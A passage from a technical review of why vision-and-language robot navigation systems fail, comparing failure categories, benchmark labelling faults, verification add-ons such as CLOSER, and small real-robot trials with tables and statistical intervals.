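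Zhou and colleagues give a separate diagnosis for each of the 18 failures on R2R-CE. Claude Opus 5.5, running separately from the model that had steered, first diagnosed each failure from the text log and then compared the diagnosis with the archived pictures. The pictures led it to change the category of two diagnoses and the details of the other sixteen, so an audit based on text logs alone would have contained many small errors and a few larger ones. The second pass can still miss errors, because a model that mistakes one object for another while steering may well make the same mistake when judging.

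Seven of the 18 failures were wrong referents, meaning the robot mistook something else for what the instruction mentioned. One instruction mentioned glass information panes in a museum. The robot took the first glass display case it saw for the panes and walked along it to the end, where a red carpet continued through the next doorway. It then turned back to the case and stopped 9.5 m from the goal with 444 of its 500 moves unused.

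Five failures were misplaced stops on an otherwise correct route. In one, the robot stopped in front of a bar counter 3.03 m from the goal, 3 cm too far away to succeed. In four others, the robot strayed too far while searching. In the worst case, it followed a red carpet through six rooms, wrote that it might have gone too far, kept going, and stopped beside the wrong fire extinguisher 34 m from the goal. In the last two failures, the robot got stuck on obstacles. In one of them, it spent more than 100 moves pushing against the threshold of the correct room while the movement function reported every step as completed.

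In most of these episodes, the robot failed long before the final stop. It ever came within 3 m of the goal in only five of the 18, although the correct door, corridor or object had been in view in 14. In 11 episodes, the robot chose the most obvious match and never reversed that choice. A check when the robot stops would catch such an error only after the robot had taken the wrong route.

In 15 of the 18 failures, the model's closing message said that it could not confirm it had arrived. In two it wrote that it had not reached the goal, and in one it claimed success. These messages seem usable as a warning signal, but that depends on how often the model also hedges after a correct stop, which an analysis of failures alone cannot show.

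### Why the shares disagree

Some of the differences come from the choice of episodes and buildings. Targets on another floor account for over a third of BeliefMapNav's failures. DAgRL had no such failures because every HM3D-OVON episode has an instance of the target on the starting floor. PreNav began with a map of walls and furniture, which made its search easier than searching an unknown building. Six of Claude Opus 5.5's 18 failures on R2R-CE happened in one palace museum, where successive rooms have similar carpets and doorways.

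The detectors also differ. PreNav's detector was trained on a fixed list of everyday categories, while BeliefMapNav's accepted free text and was supported by GPT-4o. DAgRL had no separate detector, and Claude Opus 5.5 both recognised objects and chose the movements. "Detector error" therefore doesn't refer to the same component in each study, and an end-to-end policy has no such component.

Most of the studies assign one cause to each episode, even where several contributed. Zhou and colleagues list blocked movement as the main cause of two of the 18 R2R-CE failures, but the pictures show that in ten of them the robot was blocked without being told. In the other eight of those ten, the blockage wasted moves or left the robot slightly out of position, but they list another error as the main cause. Counting every contributing cause would raise the figure for blocked movement from 11% to 56%.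 The order of events can also matter. If a robot follows the wrong corridor and then stops at the wrong sink, a researcher can classify the failure as a route error or a false stop. The CLOSER paper, for example, attributes over 90% of one system's failures to stopping errors.

Scoring errors most distort the share of failures attributed to each cause, but neither BeliefMapNav nor PreNav has a category for them. If a robot stops at a real television that nobody labelled, PreNav's rule finds no labelled television within 1 m and records a wrong target. Some of the 115 targets recorded as wrong may therefore have been correct. The position estimate was correct under this rule in 421 of PreNav's 422 successes, but this does little to validate the rule, because the benchmark's scorer uses the same map. The 2024 analysis has a similar problem, since Liu and colleagues later removed many of the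 unfamiliar-category episodes for bad labels.

The visible-target group in the Claude Opus 5.5 audit has the opposite weakness. Like the visibility-adjusted success rate, it can include robots that stopped at something other than the target, so the true number of false stops is probably higher than five. Even if half of the 39 visible-target cases were false stops, the rate would be about 8 per 100 episodes, less than half of PreNav's wrong-target rate.

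### How the mix shifts as models improve

Zhou and colleagues ran every model on the same search episodes, so their results show how the mix of failure causes changes when only the model changes. The table combines results from the three search benchmarks, with 300 episodes per model. The third column counts failures that became successes under the visibility-adjusted rule from the previous section.

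| Model | Failures | Target visible at the stop | Remaining failures | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 138 | 48 | 90 | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 119 | 42 | 77 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79 | 38 | 41 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63 | 35 | 28 | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62 | 40 | 22 | 65% |

The remaining failures fall by three quarters from the weakest model to the strongest, while the visible-target failures hardly fall at all. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they can't do anything about a missing label, so the benchmark's own faults make up a growing share of what is left. (The visibility rule credits Claude Opus 5.5 with 35 such stops and the later audit with 39, which gives some idea of how much two model-assisted reviews can differ.)

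VLFM lost 14.6% of all HM3D episodes because it could not handle stairs, and the later BeliefMapNav lost 14.2% to targets on other floors. The rate barely changed, but the share of failures rose from about 31% to 37% because BeliefMapNav failed less often for other reasons. A developer who looked only at the shares might think the newer system was worse at stairs.

In route following on R2R-CE, Claude Haiku 5.5 came within 3 m of the goal but still failed in about 9 of every 100 episodes, compared with about 2 for Claude Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5 never got near the goal in about 42 of every 100 episodes, compared with about 15 for Opus 5.5. Both kinds of failure were much rarer with Opus 5.5, but never getting near the goal remained the more common one.

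### Whether the commonest cause is the best one to fix

It is tempting to read a failure analysis as a list of priorities, with the largest category at the top. But removing a cause helps only if the robot then completes the rest of the task. If a share $f$ of all episodes fails from some cause, and a share $r$ of those episodes would succeed once the cause was gone, success rises by

$$\Delta = f \cdot r.$$

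Sorting failures gives an estimate of $f$ but not of $r$. To find $r$, researchers have to remove the cause and run the robot again.

A few studies have done this for recognition. Yokoyama and colleagues added an open-vocabulary detector to DAgRL. Feng and colleagues replaced PreNav's detector with the simulator's own object labels, which raised success from 70.3% to 82.5%. In *Enhancing Multi-Robot Semantic Navigation Through Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Score Collaboration*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2024) made a similar change to MCoCoNav, an older system in which up to three robots search a building together and share a map. They also counted "detection traps", in which a robot mistook another object for the goal. The table compares the failures that each change targeted with the gain in success. The MCoCoNav comparison is based on the assumption that each trap caused one of the benchmark's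 1,000 episodes to fail.

| System and change | Targeted failures per 100 episodes | Gain in success, points | Gain as a share of targeted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgRL, unfamiliar names, detector added | 34.6 | 18.8 | 54% |
| PreNav, simulator's labels | 19.0 | 12.2 | 64% |
| MCoCoNav, one robot, simulator's labels | 13.2 | 10.2 | 77% |
| MCoCoNav, two robots, simulator's labels | 15.6 | 15.6 | 100% |
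| MCoCoNav, three robots, simulator's labels | 19.2 | 19.1 | 99% |

The last column is a rough estimate of $r$, because better recognition can also rescue episodes outside the targeted group. Still, the MCoCoNav results show that removing one cause of failure can increase failures from others. With one robot, the simulator's labels eliminated all 132 traps, but failures from other causes rose from 23.4% of episodes to 26.4%. A robot that avoids a decoy must still find the real target within its 500 steps, and a single robot sometimes can't. Two or three robots search faster, so almost every episode saved from a trap seems to have become a success.

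The value of one repair can therefore depend on another. Adding a third robot raised MCoCoNav's success rate by only 0.4 points when it used its own object recognition, but by 3.9 points when it had the simulator's labels. Traps also rose from 132 with one robot to 192 with three, presumably because more robots looked at more objects. Better exploration can make false detections more common, which could easily be mistaken for a worse detector.

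Part of PreNav's shortfall may come from mismatched labels, because the simulator's object labels and the map used to judge success come from separate annotations that don't fully agree. In a wider test with ten types of target, 57 searches were for a clock in one building, but the labels given to the robot there included no clocks. The robot with supposedly perfect recognition failed all 57, while the one with the ordinary detector succeeded in 32. Clocks are not among the six targets behind the 82.5%, but the example shows that errors in the benchmark can affect even an experiment with ideal perception.

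Replacing the detector with a better real one has a less predictable effect. When Feng and colleagues replaced Mask R-CNN with the newer SAM 3 in the ten-target test, success rose from 41% to 71% for refrigerators but fell from 80% to 54% for potted plants. Success across all ten targets fell slightly, from 44.2% to 42.7%. In DAgRL, the detector that doubled success on unfamiliar names also lowered it by almost three points on familiar ones. By contrast, changing PreNav's search to use boxes for more of the furniture raised success on the six main targets from 64.3% to 70.3%, even though failed searches were a small category in the analysis of the improved system.

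Zhou and colleagues' tests of extra tools show a similar pattern in instruction following. The score of a small model, Qwen 3.5 4B, rose from 5% to 43% on R2R-CE when it had to make every move through a trained network that proposes nearby points to walk to. The same restriction changed Claude Opus 5.5's score by about one point. The small model evidently had severe trouble moving step by step, while the large one had hardly any.

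The R2R-CE audit also identified missing movement feedback as one of two main problems, which suggests giving the model a map and an estimate of its own position. Adding just these raised Claude Opus 5.5's score only from 82.3% to 82.7%, and lowered Claude Fable 5.1's from 83% to 79%. When Claude Opus 5.5 could choose between single steps and proposed points, it reached 85.7%, and adding the map and position estimate raised that to 88.0%. The map and position estimate therefore seem to have helped only once the model also had a better way to move. The smaller differences could be chance, because the Claude Opus 5.5 scores are averages of three runs on the same 100 episodes and Claude Fable 5.1's 79% comes from a single run.

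## Tests with wrong instructions, missing objects and physical robots

The benchmarks discussed so far give the robot a correct instruction and a target that exists, but people's instructions can be wrong. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VLN-NF*, cite a 2002 psychology study in which people misremembered an object's location in about one of every seven attempts. Objects also move after a robot has seen them, and real doorways and corridors cause problems that scanned ones don't. Researchers have tested all of these conditions, mostly on a small scale.

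### Instructions that contain an error

*Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Taioli, Rosa and colleagues, 2024) found that success drops by up to 25% when instructions contain errors, a finding that *When Agents Get Lost* (Shami, Abedini and colleagues, 2026) repeats. Taioli, Rosa and colleagues started from the 1,839 R2R-CE episodes in unfamiliar buildings, removed unsuitable ones and swapped words in the remaining instructions. The swaps imitate mistakes people plausibly make, such as "left" for "right", a sofa for a chair in the same room, or a bathroom for the bedroom next to it. Some instructions contained several kinds of error.

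Among six system variants tested on instructions with up to three errors each, the largest fall in success rate was reported as "-25%". This could mean 25 percentage points or 25 per cent of the original rate. If a system normally succeeds 60% of the time, the first would leave 35% and the second 45%. The abstract, introduction and chart caption all use the same ambiguous form, so the underlying rates are needed to tell which is meant. The systems date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about the general models that now lead on R2R-CE.

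The score is also hard to interpret because the goal stayed in the same place when the instruction changed. A robot that obeys "go left" fails if the goal is to the right. In one example, the altered instruction sent the robot left out of a bathroom and then told it to turn at a big clock. The robot stopped in the wrong place without passing a big clock. A careful person would have realized from the missing clock that something was wrong and gone back to ask, but noticing the problem doesn't improve a robot's score. The fall in success therefore includes failures by robots that followed the wrong instruction and by robots that it confused.

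Taioli and colleagues also trained a network to compare an instruction with the images from a finished run and mark the words that are probably wrong. It found 8 episodes in R2R-CE and 10 in RxR-CE whose original instructions were incorrect or ambiguous. A follow-up, *I2EDL* (2024), runs the detector during the run so the robot can ask the user about the suspect word.

Tests with planted errors don't measure how often ordinary wording causes failures, but Shami and colleagues provide a rough figure from outdoors. They studied GROKE, a system in which language models follow street directions on a text version of OpenStreetMap, without a camera. Annotators sorted 492 failures, which made up 35% of the instructions tested, and could give each one several causes. They linked 23.2% of the failures to the wording and 74.2% to the system's own limitations, such as stopping in the wrong place. Wording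 therefore contributed to failure in about 8 of every 100 instructions. Many of those cases involved phrases like "the red building", which a system can't identify on a map without colours but might identify with a camera.

### Targets that are not there

Su and colleagues built a benchmark in which half of the instructions name a missing object. They took instructions from REVERIE, an older dataset that names an object in a distant room, and made a false version of each. A language model replaced the object with another that would be plausible in that room, and an open-vocabulary detector searched every picture of the room for the replacement. If the detector found it, the language model chose another. A manual check of 5% of the pairs found errors in fewer than 2%.

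The test set has 718 pairs in ten unfamiliar buildings. The robot moves between fixed viewpoints and ends each episode by naming an object or answering "not found". The correct answer depends only on the room in the instruction. If someone asks for the plate in the kitchen but the plate is in the lounge, the robot should answer "not found".

A robot could get half of these answers right by always replying "not found", so Su and colleagues score the search as well as the answer:

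$$\text{REV-SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,D_i\,C_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)\min\!\left(1,\frac{p_i}{\ell_i}\right).$$

In episode $i$, $R_i$ is 1 if the robot reached the right room and $D_i$ is 1 if its final answer was correct. $C_i$ is the share of the room's labelled objects that came into view, $p_i$ is the length of the robot's search inside the room, and $\ell_i$ is the length of a reference search. The last two factors in the formula lower the score when a search is longer or shorter than the reference. A robot that reaches the room, answers correctly and sees 80% of the objects, but searches only half as far as the reference, scores 0.4. As written, the formula also lowers the score of a robot that spots a real target from the doorway and stops there.

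All the scores were very low on a scale of 0 to 100. A trained navigation network called DUET scored 4.2, and two systems based on language models scored 1.0 and 1.5. ROAM, the method that Su and colleagues propose, uses a trained network to reach the room and then language and vision models to direct the search inside it. It scored 6.1, a gain of 1.9 points over DUET, which the paper describes as a 45% improvement.

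These scores show that none of the systems reliably combined arrival, a thorough search and the right answer. They don't mean that ROAM answered correctly 6% of the time, since a correct answer after a poor search adds little to the score. Nor do they measure how far the success rate falls when the target is missing. The comparison suggests why a "not found" option isn't enough by itself. When Su and colleagues added it to a trained policy as an extra action, the policy tended to use it too early. Many different search paths through a room are reasonable, and the training examples contain no clear signal that a search is complete.

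### Remembered objects that have moved

A robot that works in the same building every day can save time by going straight to where it last saw an object. If it doesn't detect the object there, either someone has moved it or the robot has failed to recognise it. Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, tested whether a robot can tell these cases apart. They used a Boston Dynamics Spot with four fixed cameras and a small VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, to verify targets.

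The first test was how well the VLM recognised objects that were present. A human viewer could see the target in 63 of 256 images, and the VLM missed it in 21 of those. The Wilson interval for that miss rate is 23% to 46%, but the rate varied widely between targets. The VLM missed a blue office chair in 10 of 15 images and a red stool in 10 of 16, but never missed an orange cone. It raised no false alarms in the other 193 images. The $3/n$ rule would put the false-alarm rate below about 1.6%, but it assumes independent trials, and images from neighbouring cameras and viewpoints aren't independent. Broader wording, such as "find the chair", recovered 11 of the 21 misses but also led the VLM to accept a different chair, which could make the robot stop at the wrong object.

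Looking again from the same viewpoint didn't do much to correct the VLM's errors. The robot visited each of eight viewpoints six times, leaving between visits, with the target in plain view. The VLM gave the same answer in 36 of the 40 pairs of consecutive visits, whereas independent errors would have produced about 20 such pairs. Shrote and colleagues then removed the objects and repeated all 48 visits. At each of the three viewpoints for the blue chair, the VLM detected no chair on any of the six visits when it was present or the six after it was removed.

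A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the robot starts with probability $q$ that the object is still there. If the VLM misses a present object with probability $m$, never reports an absent one, and makes each error independently, then after $k$ misses

$$P(\text{still there}) = \frac{q\,m^k}{q\,m^k + 1 - q}.$$

With $q = 0.95$ and the average miss rate of one third, six misses reduce the probability that the chair is still there to 2.5%. With the chair's own miss rate of two thirds, they reduce it only to 63%. At a viewpoint from which the VLM always misses the chair, $m = 1$ and the probability stays at 95% however often the robot looks. A robot that assumes independent errors can therefore become almost certain that a chair has gone while its camera is pointing at it. An earlier updating method that Shrote and colleagues adapted for comparison gave 2.9% whether the chair was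 present or had been removed.

Under their own method, the robot stops driving directly to an object's remembered location after one failed check, without trying to decide whether the object has gone. It keeps the record and restores it if the object turns up again. The researchers removed the red stool, let the robot fail to find it once, and then started new searches from three positions. A version that forgot earlier failures chose the old location all three times, while the new version chose an unexplored frontier each time. All three decisions followed the same earlier failure, so they aren't independent trials. Each search ended once the robot had chosen a destination, so the experiment shows a change in where the robot decides to go but doesn't measure whether it finds more objects. Elsewhere in the tests, an operator drove the robot on long legs. The rule would also stop the robot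 from driving directly to the blue chair after one miss, even though the chair was there all along.

### The same system in real and simulated buildings

Researchers rarely run one system both in simulation and in real buildings and then sort the failures from each. *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (Chandaka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a study of ReasonNav, a wheeled robot that looks for a room by its number. A detector finds doors, people and direction signs, and GPT-4.1 chooses whether to approach one of them or explore a frontier. The robot can read signs and ask people for directions. It succeeds if it reads the right room label within 15 minutes. Because the goals are room numbers, the trials test search in large buildings more than the ability to follow open-vocabulary instructions.

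ReasonNav succeeded in 7 of 12 trials in two university buildings and in 8 of 14 in a simulated hospital. The Wilson intervals are 32% to 81% and 33% to 79%, so the similar rates don't establish that the simulation predicts real performance. In the real buildings, the robot succeeded in 5 of 10 trials in one and 2 of 2 in the other. Without signs or people to consult, it succeeded in only 1 of the 12 real trials but in 6 of the 14 simulated ones.

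Chandaka and colleagues reasoned that long runs usually fail for several reasons, so they listed up to three contributing causes for each failure and reported how often each cause appeared.

| Contributing cause | Real buildings, 5 failures | Simulated hospital, 6 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect detection | 33.33% | 21.43% |
| Missed detection | 26.67% | 21.43% |
| Reasoning failure | 20.00% | 7.14% |
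| Wrong information from a person | 13.33% | 0% |
| Mapping or localisation failure | 6.67% | 14.29% |
| Planner or controller failure | 0% | 28.57% |

The real-world percentages appear to be shares of causes, not of failures. Five failures with three causes each make 15 causes, and the column matches 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 out of 15 exactly. Incorrect detection is a third of those causes, but it contributed to all five failures if a cause can appear only once per failure. The simulated column matches 3, 3, 1, 0, 2 and 4 out of 14, which adds up to only 92.86%. Either the table leaves out one cause, or these percentages are shares of the 14 trials. If they are shares of trials, readers can't compare the two columns directly because the denominators differ.

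Planner or controller trouble probably contributed to four of the six simulated failures and to none of the five real ones. The $3/n$ shortcut is too rough for so few cases, but the exact formula behind it, $1 - 0.05^{1/5}$, gives an upper limit of 45% for the share of real failures involving such trouble. The Wilson interval for the simulated share is 30% to 90%. The ranges overlap, so the difference could be chance, though there are plausible reasons for it. The simulated hospital had narrow corridors that slowed the path planner, while the real buildings had posters that the detector mistook for signs and room labels. Wrong information from people also contributed to failures in the real buildings, but never in the simulation, where staff gave scripted answers.

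### A four-legged robot that can't feel its turns

Zhou and colleagues tested their camera-and-movement interface on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with Claude Fable 5 choosing the moves. Of the 31 tasks, the robot completed 21 fully, completed one partly and failed eight, and a camera fault ended the remaining one. The Wilson interval for 21 successes out of 31 would be 50% to 81%, but it means little because the tasks were hand-picked.

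The robot completed all eight tasks that required it to evaluate a condition or report what it saw. One task was to go to a purple mouse pad if 1 + 1 is 3 and to some yellow tape otherwise. Eight successes out of eight are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%. The robot failed both counting tasks. In one, it was supposed to turn after the second pillar but turned after the third. In a separate task, it turned around to look for a robot arm it had seen earlier, but stopped at a monitor on a cart and reported that as the arm.

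Two runs had the same start and the same instruction: leave through the door, turn left and walk to a cardboard figure. In one, the robot cleared the doorway before turning and reached the figure. In the other, it turned while still in the doorway, caught its rear on the edge of the wall and misjudged its position until someone stopped the run. In a third run, the robot got caught at a kitchen doorway, but the model identified the robot's unseen rear as the problem and freed it with small turns. The model could evidently reason about the robot's body, but it didn't always do so.

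A different failure came from the movement function, which reported the requested turn instead of the actual one. On the way from an elevator to a fire hydrant, the model requested a right turn of about 90 degrees, but the robot turned only about 11. The robot then moved in the wrong direction until someone stopped it. Measuring the robot's actual heading might have prevented this, but better language understanding wouldn't have.

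### Collisions and path quality

*Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2026) measured contact with obstacles directly. It tested five navigation models on two robots in five places: a corridor, an office loop, a staircase, a hall with several similar doors, and a snowy car park. These models follow goal images and don't interpret language commands or look for objects. An operator first drives the route while the robot stores pictures along it. The model then compares the current camera image with the stored ones and outputs the next movement.

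The tracked robot, Bunker, had no separate collision avoidance, and each run ended at the first contact. For the 28 m office loop, the table adds calculations of the Wilson interval for the share of runs with a collision and of the average distance travelled per collision.

| Model | Corridor collisions | Office collisions | Wilson interval, office | Distance per collision, office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
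| GNM | 0 of 3 | 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% | 39 m |
| ViNT | 0 of 3 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% | 325 m |
| NoMaD | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% | 150 m |
| NaviBridger | 2 of 3 | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% | 12 m |
| CrossFormer | 3 of 3 | – | – | – |

NoMaD and GNM each did well in one place and poorly in the other, so generalising from one place to another is risky. NoMaD hit something in every run of a corridor under 4 m long, but completed most of the much longer office loops without contact. GNM had no collisions in three corridor runs, a result consistent with a true collision rate of up to 63%, and it collided in half of the office runs. ViNT collided only once in 325 m. If collisions occur randomly along the route, the 95% range for its collision rate is from one every 58 m to one every 13 km.

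The other robot, a Spot, has a built-in controller that prevents collisions, so its runs test how well the models follow a route without the risk of contact. In the hall, the robot had to leave through one door and enter the third on the left. NoMaD signalled that it had reached the goal in all five runs, but ended 8 m away on average. CrossFormer also signalled success in all five, but ended about 10.6 m away and travelled 29 m on a 20 m route. On the stairs, NaviBridger travelled an average of 13 m to cover a route of just over 6 m. The researchers also added blur or sun glare to the stored corridor pictures. GNM and ViNT had each recognised the goal in all three normal runs. With the altered pictures, GNM recognised it in three of six runs and ViNT in five of six.

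The collision rates don't apply directly to robots that follow language, especially those that plan on a depth map as VLFM does. They are more relevant to end-to-end policies that turn camera images directly into movements. Confusion between similar doors is likely to affect a wider range of robots, because a robot told to enter "the third door on the left" must tell that door from its neighbours. The results from Spot show that a controller can prevent contact without making the robot better at finding the right place.

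### Hazards, missed goals and hours of operation

A robot that doesn't arrive usually wastes someone's time, but one that hits a person, falls down a staircase or blocks an exit can cause injury. A success rate groups these outcomes together or hides them. Chandaka and colleagues count both collisions and timeouts as failures, so their trials give no collision rate. In the trials by Zhou and colleagues, most failures were harmless in themselves, such as stopping at the wrong chair. But the run in which the robot got caught at the kitchen doorway and freed itself counts as a success, even though it hit the building.

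A robot can also cause harm without contact. Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, gave language models a written fire scenario with four directions to choose from, one of which led to important thesis documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit in 67 of 100 runs and the documents in 32. GPT-5 chose the exit every time, which puts its failure rate on that prompt below about 3%. Both models are now old, the test involved no robot, and repeating one prompt 100 times reveals little about other emergencies. Still, a robot guided by the wrong choice could lead people away from the exit even if it drove flawlessly and stopped exactly at its chosen destination.

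None of these physical studies records long unattended operation. Zhou and colleagues say that sustained autonomy is untested and that each episode starts from a prepared state and ends with a reset. A reset removes the outdated memories, low batteries and half-finished tasks that would build up in a home.

The $3/n$ rule also works for time. If a robot runs for $T$ hours without a harmful event, and such events occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about $3/T$ per hour. To show that a robot causes fewer than one harmful event per 1,000 hours, its owner would need to run it for 3,000 hours without one, which is about four months of continuous running. The 12 real trials of the complete ReasonNav system total at most 1.7 hours.

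## Experiments that check a decision before the robot commits to it

In the benchmarks, a wrong stop is the only mistake a robot can't undo, because the stop command ends the episode. Several research groups have therefore added a check that can reject a decision before the robot acts on it.

The most detailed of these experiments is in *CLOSER* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents an add-on for object search. The add-on takes control when a detector reports a possible target and returns control after accepting or rejecting the object, so the host system explores and maps as before. Wu and colleagues attached it to eight existing systems, including VLFM.

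### How CLOSER examines a candidate

Suppose a robot is looking for a bed and the detector outlines something at the far end of a room. CLOSER then runs this loop:

1. A tracking program follows the outlined object from picture to picture, so that later views count as evidence about the same candidate.
2. The system stores up to four views. Consecutive pictures are often nearly identical, so a new one must differ enough from every stored view, as measured by the image model CLIP. Once the store is full, the system keeps whichever four of the five differ most from one another.
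3. A VLM, fine-tuned for this job from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, assigns probabilities to "yes", "no" and "uncertain" for each stored view.
4. A small network combines these probabilities, up to twelve numbers, into a single verdict.
5. On "yes" the robot stops at the object, and on "no" it resumes exploring. On "uncertain" it moves closer, along a path of eight points 25 cm apart that another network draws from the object's outline and depth. New views enter the loop on the way, and the robot drops the rest of the path as soon as the verdict becomes "yes" or "no".

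Once the object is less than 1 m away, moving closer is unlikely to reveal much more, so CLOSER picks the higher-scoring answer, "yes" or "no". If the tracker loses the object, the robot goes back to exploring.

The training labels give "uncertain" a narrow meaning. Wu and colleagues labelled a view "uncertain", whether or not the object was the target, if the object covered less than 2% of the picture, if its outline filled less than 40% of the box around it (a sign that something was partly hiding it), or if it was more than 3 m away on average. They labelled only the remaining views "yes" or "no", based on the simulator's annotations.

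The VLM therefore learned to recognise poor views, which the robot can improve by moving, but not to recognise which objects it is bad at identifying. These rules count a sharp, close picture of an odd-looking daybed as a sufficient view, so the training pushes the VLM to commit to a decision.

### Where the prevented failures went

Wu and colleagues compared five stopping rules on VLFM, using the 1,000 validation episodes of HM3D v2. They assigned each failed episode one cause, checking first for a false stop, then for a false reject, then for anything else. The table shows percentages. "Everything else" is the remainder after the first three columns. The last column, calculated from the first two, is the share of the robot's stops that were correct.

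| Stopping rule | Success | False stops | False rejects | Everything else | Correct stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM's own | 63.6 | 19.4 | 13.8 | 3.2 | 77 |
| Yes/no check by GPT-4o-mini | 64.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 11.8 | 85 |
| Yes/no check by a local model | 64.4 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 7.8 | 83 |
| "Uncertain" allowed, no approach | 65.3 | 8.7 | 15.1 | 10.9 | 88 |
| Full CLOSER | 66.1 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 18.2 | 91 |

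With its own rule, VLFM failed in 36.4% of episodes. False stops and false rejects accounted for 33.2 percentage points, over 90% of the failures, and exploration and all other causes for the remaining 3.2. A perfect check might raise success to almost 97% if every episode lost to a false stop or false reject then succeeded.

CLOSER is far from perfect, but it did remove more than half of the targeted failures. False stops fell by 13.0 points and false rejects by 4.5, a total of 17.5. Success rose by only 2.5. The other 15.0 points turned up under "everything else", which grew from 3.2% to 18.2%. In the terms of the earlier formula $\Delta = f \cdot r$, about 14% of the removed failures became successes, compared with 54% to 100% for the recognition repairs in DAgRL, PreNav and MCoCoNav. (These are net changes. Some episodes may have moved the other way.)

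A false stop ends the episode, which hides anything that would have gone wrong later. As in the MCoCoNav experiment, a robot that avoided the wrong object often failed anyway, here because it ran out of steps, hit something or was still examining a candidate at the end. Wu and colleagues don't break down the 18.2%, but VLFM's inability to use stairs, which caused it to fail 14.6% of episodes in its original tests, may account for much of it. If the only bed is upstairs and the robot stops at a sofa downstairs, the episode counts as a false stop under the sorting rule. If the robot rejects the sofa, it still can't reach the bed, and the episode counts as a failed search. If stairs do explain much of the 18.2%, the original 90% greatly overstates how much success VLFM was losing through bad stopping decisions.

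A gain of 2.5 points on 1,000 episodes isn't strong evidence by itself. VLFM's 63.6% is also the same figure that Gao and colleagues list for it from earlier work, and if the baseline was an old result, small differences in set-up could matter. The better evidence is that success rose in all 24 combinations of eight systems and three datasets, by 0.7 to 4.9 points and by 3.6 on average. The smallest gains came with ApexNav, which already combines several views of each candidate. Other checks have effects of about the same size. *ERA* (2026) reports that removing target verification lowered success on HM3D v2 from 70.1% to 67.6%. Most of that loss came from removing a component that corrects the object's estimated position, while the checks made just before stopping were worth only 0.3 points.

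Success rate understates the benefit of CLOSER, though, because it doesn't penalize wrong stops. If a correct stop again earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $c$, then over 100 episodes VLFM scores $63.6 - 19.4c$ with its own rule and $66.1 - 6.4c$ with CLOSER. CLOSER adds 2.5 points when $c = 0$ and 15.5 when $c = 1$. When $c = 4$, VLFM scores −14.0 alone, which is worse than never stopping, and 40.5 with CLOSER. The check is therefore very useful for a hospital that would rather have a robot come back empty-handed than wait at the wrong bed.

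### Why a yes/no check helps less

*ReMemNav* (2026) uses the simplest form of check. When a VLM identifies a direction where the target may be visible, the system queries a VLM about the single image from that direction. The robot starts its final approach only if both answers are positive. The second answer can overturn an acceptance but not a rejection, so it can remove false stops but risks adding false rejects.

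That is roughly what happened with the local yes/no check on VLFM. False stops fell from 19.4% to 13.6%, while false rejects rose slightly, from 13.8% to 14.2%. If a distant picture shows one end of something long and beige, the picture may simply not contain the answer. A yes/no checker has to output one anyway, and its first verdict settles the matter. GPT-4o-mini did somewhat better on both kinds of error, but it still raised success by only 1.3 points. (It is also a small model from 2024, so its result says little about what current commercial models would do as checkers.)

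Allowing "uncertain" doesn't solve the problem by itself. In the fourth row of the table, CLOSER could defer its verdict, but VLFM kept following its own exploration plan and often never came back with a better view. False stops fell to 8.7%, but false rejects rose to 15.1%, the highest of the five, because an unresolved "uncertain" has the same effect as a "no". When the robot moved closer to settle the question, false rejects fell to 9.3%.

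The way the robot moves to get more views also affects how often it reaches a correct verdict. Wu and colleagues compared several ways of moving, using candidates whose first verdict was "uncertain". Turning on the spot led to a correct verdict in 32.4% of cases. Driving straight at the object raised this to 61.7% but added 2.84 m of travel. The path network reached 83.6% and added only 1.69 m, because its training examples kept well away from walls and corners that might block the view. The poor result for turning on the spot fits the experiment by Shrote and colleagues, in which a VLM repeated its mistakes whenever the robot looked again from the same place.

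### Confidence thresholds in unfamiliar scenes

A simpler way to get an "uncertain" answer is to keep the yes/no checker and have it defer whenever its confidence is below a cutoff chosen on validation data. Wu and colleagues built this version from the same base model and training pictures, fixed the cutoff once on HM3D, and then changed the test data. The rates below are per candidate, so they aren't comparable with the episode rates above. A false stop here means the checker accepted an object that wasn't the target.

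| Test data | Poor views deferred: threshold / CLOSER | False stops: threshold / CLOSER | False rejects: threshold / CLOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| HM3D, new buildings | 81.4 / 84.6 | 12.6 / 7.5 | 11.2 / 8.4 |
| MP3D | 63.7 / 82.1 | 17.9 / 8.6 | 15.8 / 9.3 |
| Hard rendered views | 46.8 / 79.2 | 23.4 / 9.8 | 20.7 / 10.9 |

The cutoff works only while confidence means the same thing as it did on the validation data. Suppose distant objects in that data usually got a confidence below 0.8, so the developer set the cutoff at 0.8. If the checker gives similar objects 0.9 in a different collection of buildings, they pass, and the checker makes a firm decision on a view that doesn't support one. Among the hard rendered views, this happened to more than half of the poor ones. The robot has no labelled examples from the new building, so it can't detect the change or reset the cutoff.

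Whether CLOSER outputs "uncertain" depends on how large, complete and near the object looks, and these cues mean much the same in any building. The comparison slightly favors CLOSER because its training and the test used the same definition of a poor view. The hard rendered views also resemble 18,320 pictures in the training set. But the yes/no model was trained on those pictures too, and the definition of a poor view doesn't affect which stops count as false, so the gap in the middle column looks real.

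Even on familiar data, the yes/no checker correctly accepted fewer clearly visible targets with the threshold (79.8%) than without it (87.4%), because some good views also had low confidence.

### Sofas, stools and sinks

Some pairs of objects have very high error rates that don't show up in the averages. This table gives the percentage of look-alikes that each rule accepted as the target.

| Look-alike | Detector only | Yes/no check | CLOSER |
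|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa taken for a bed | 79.2 | 53.1 | 35.4 |
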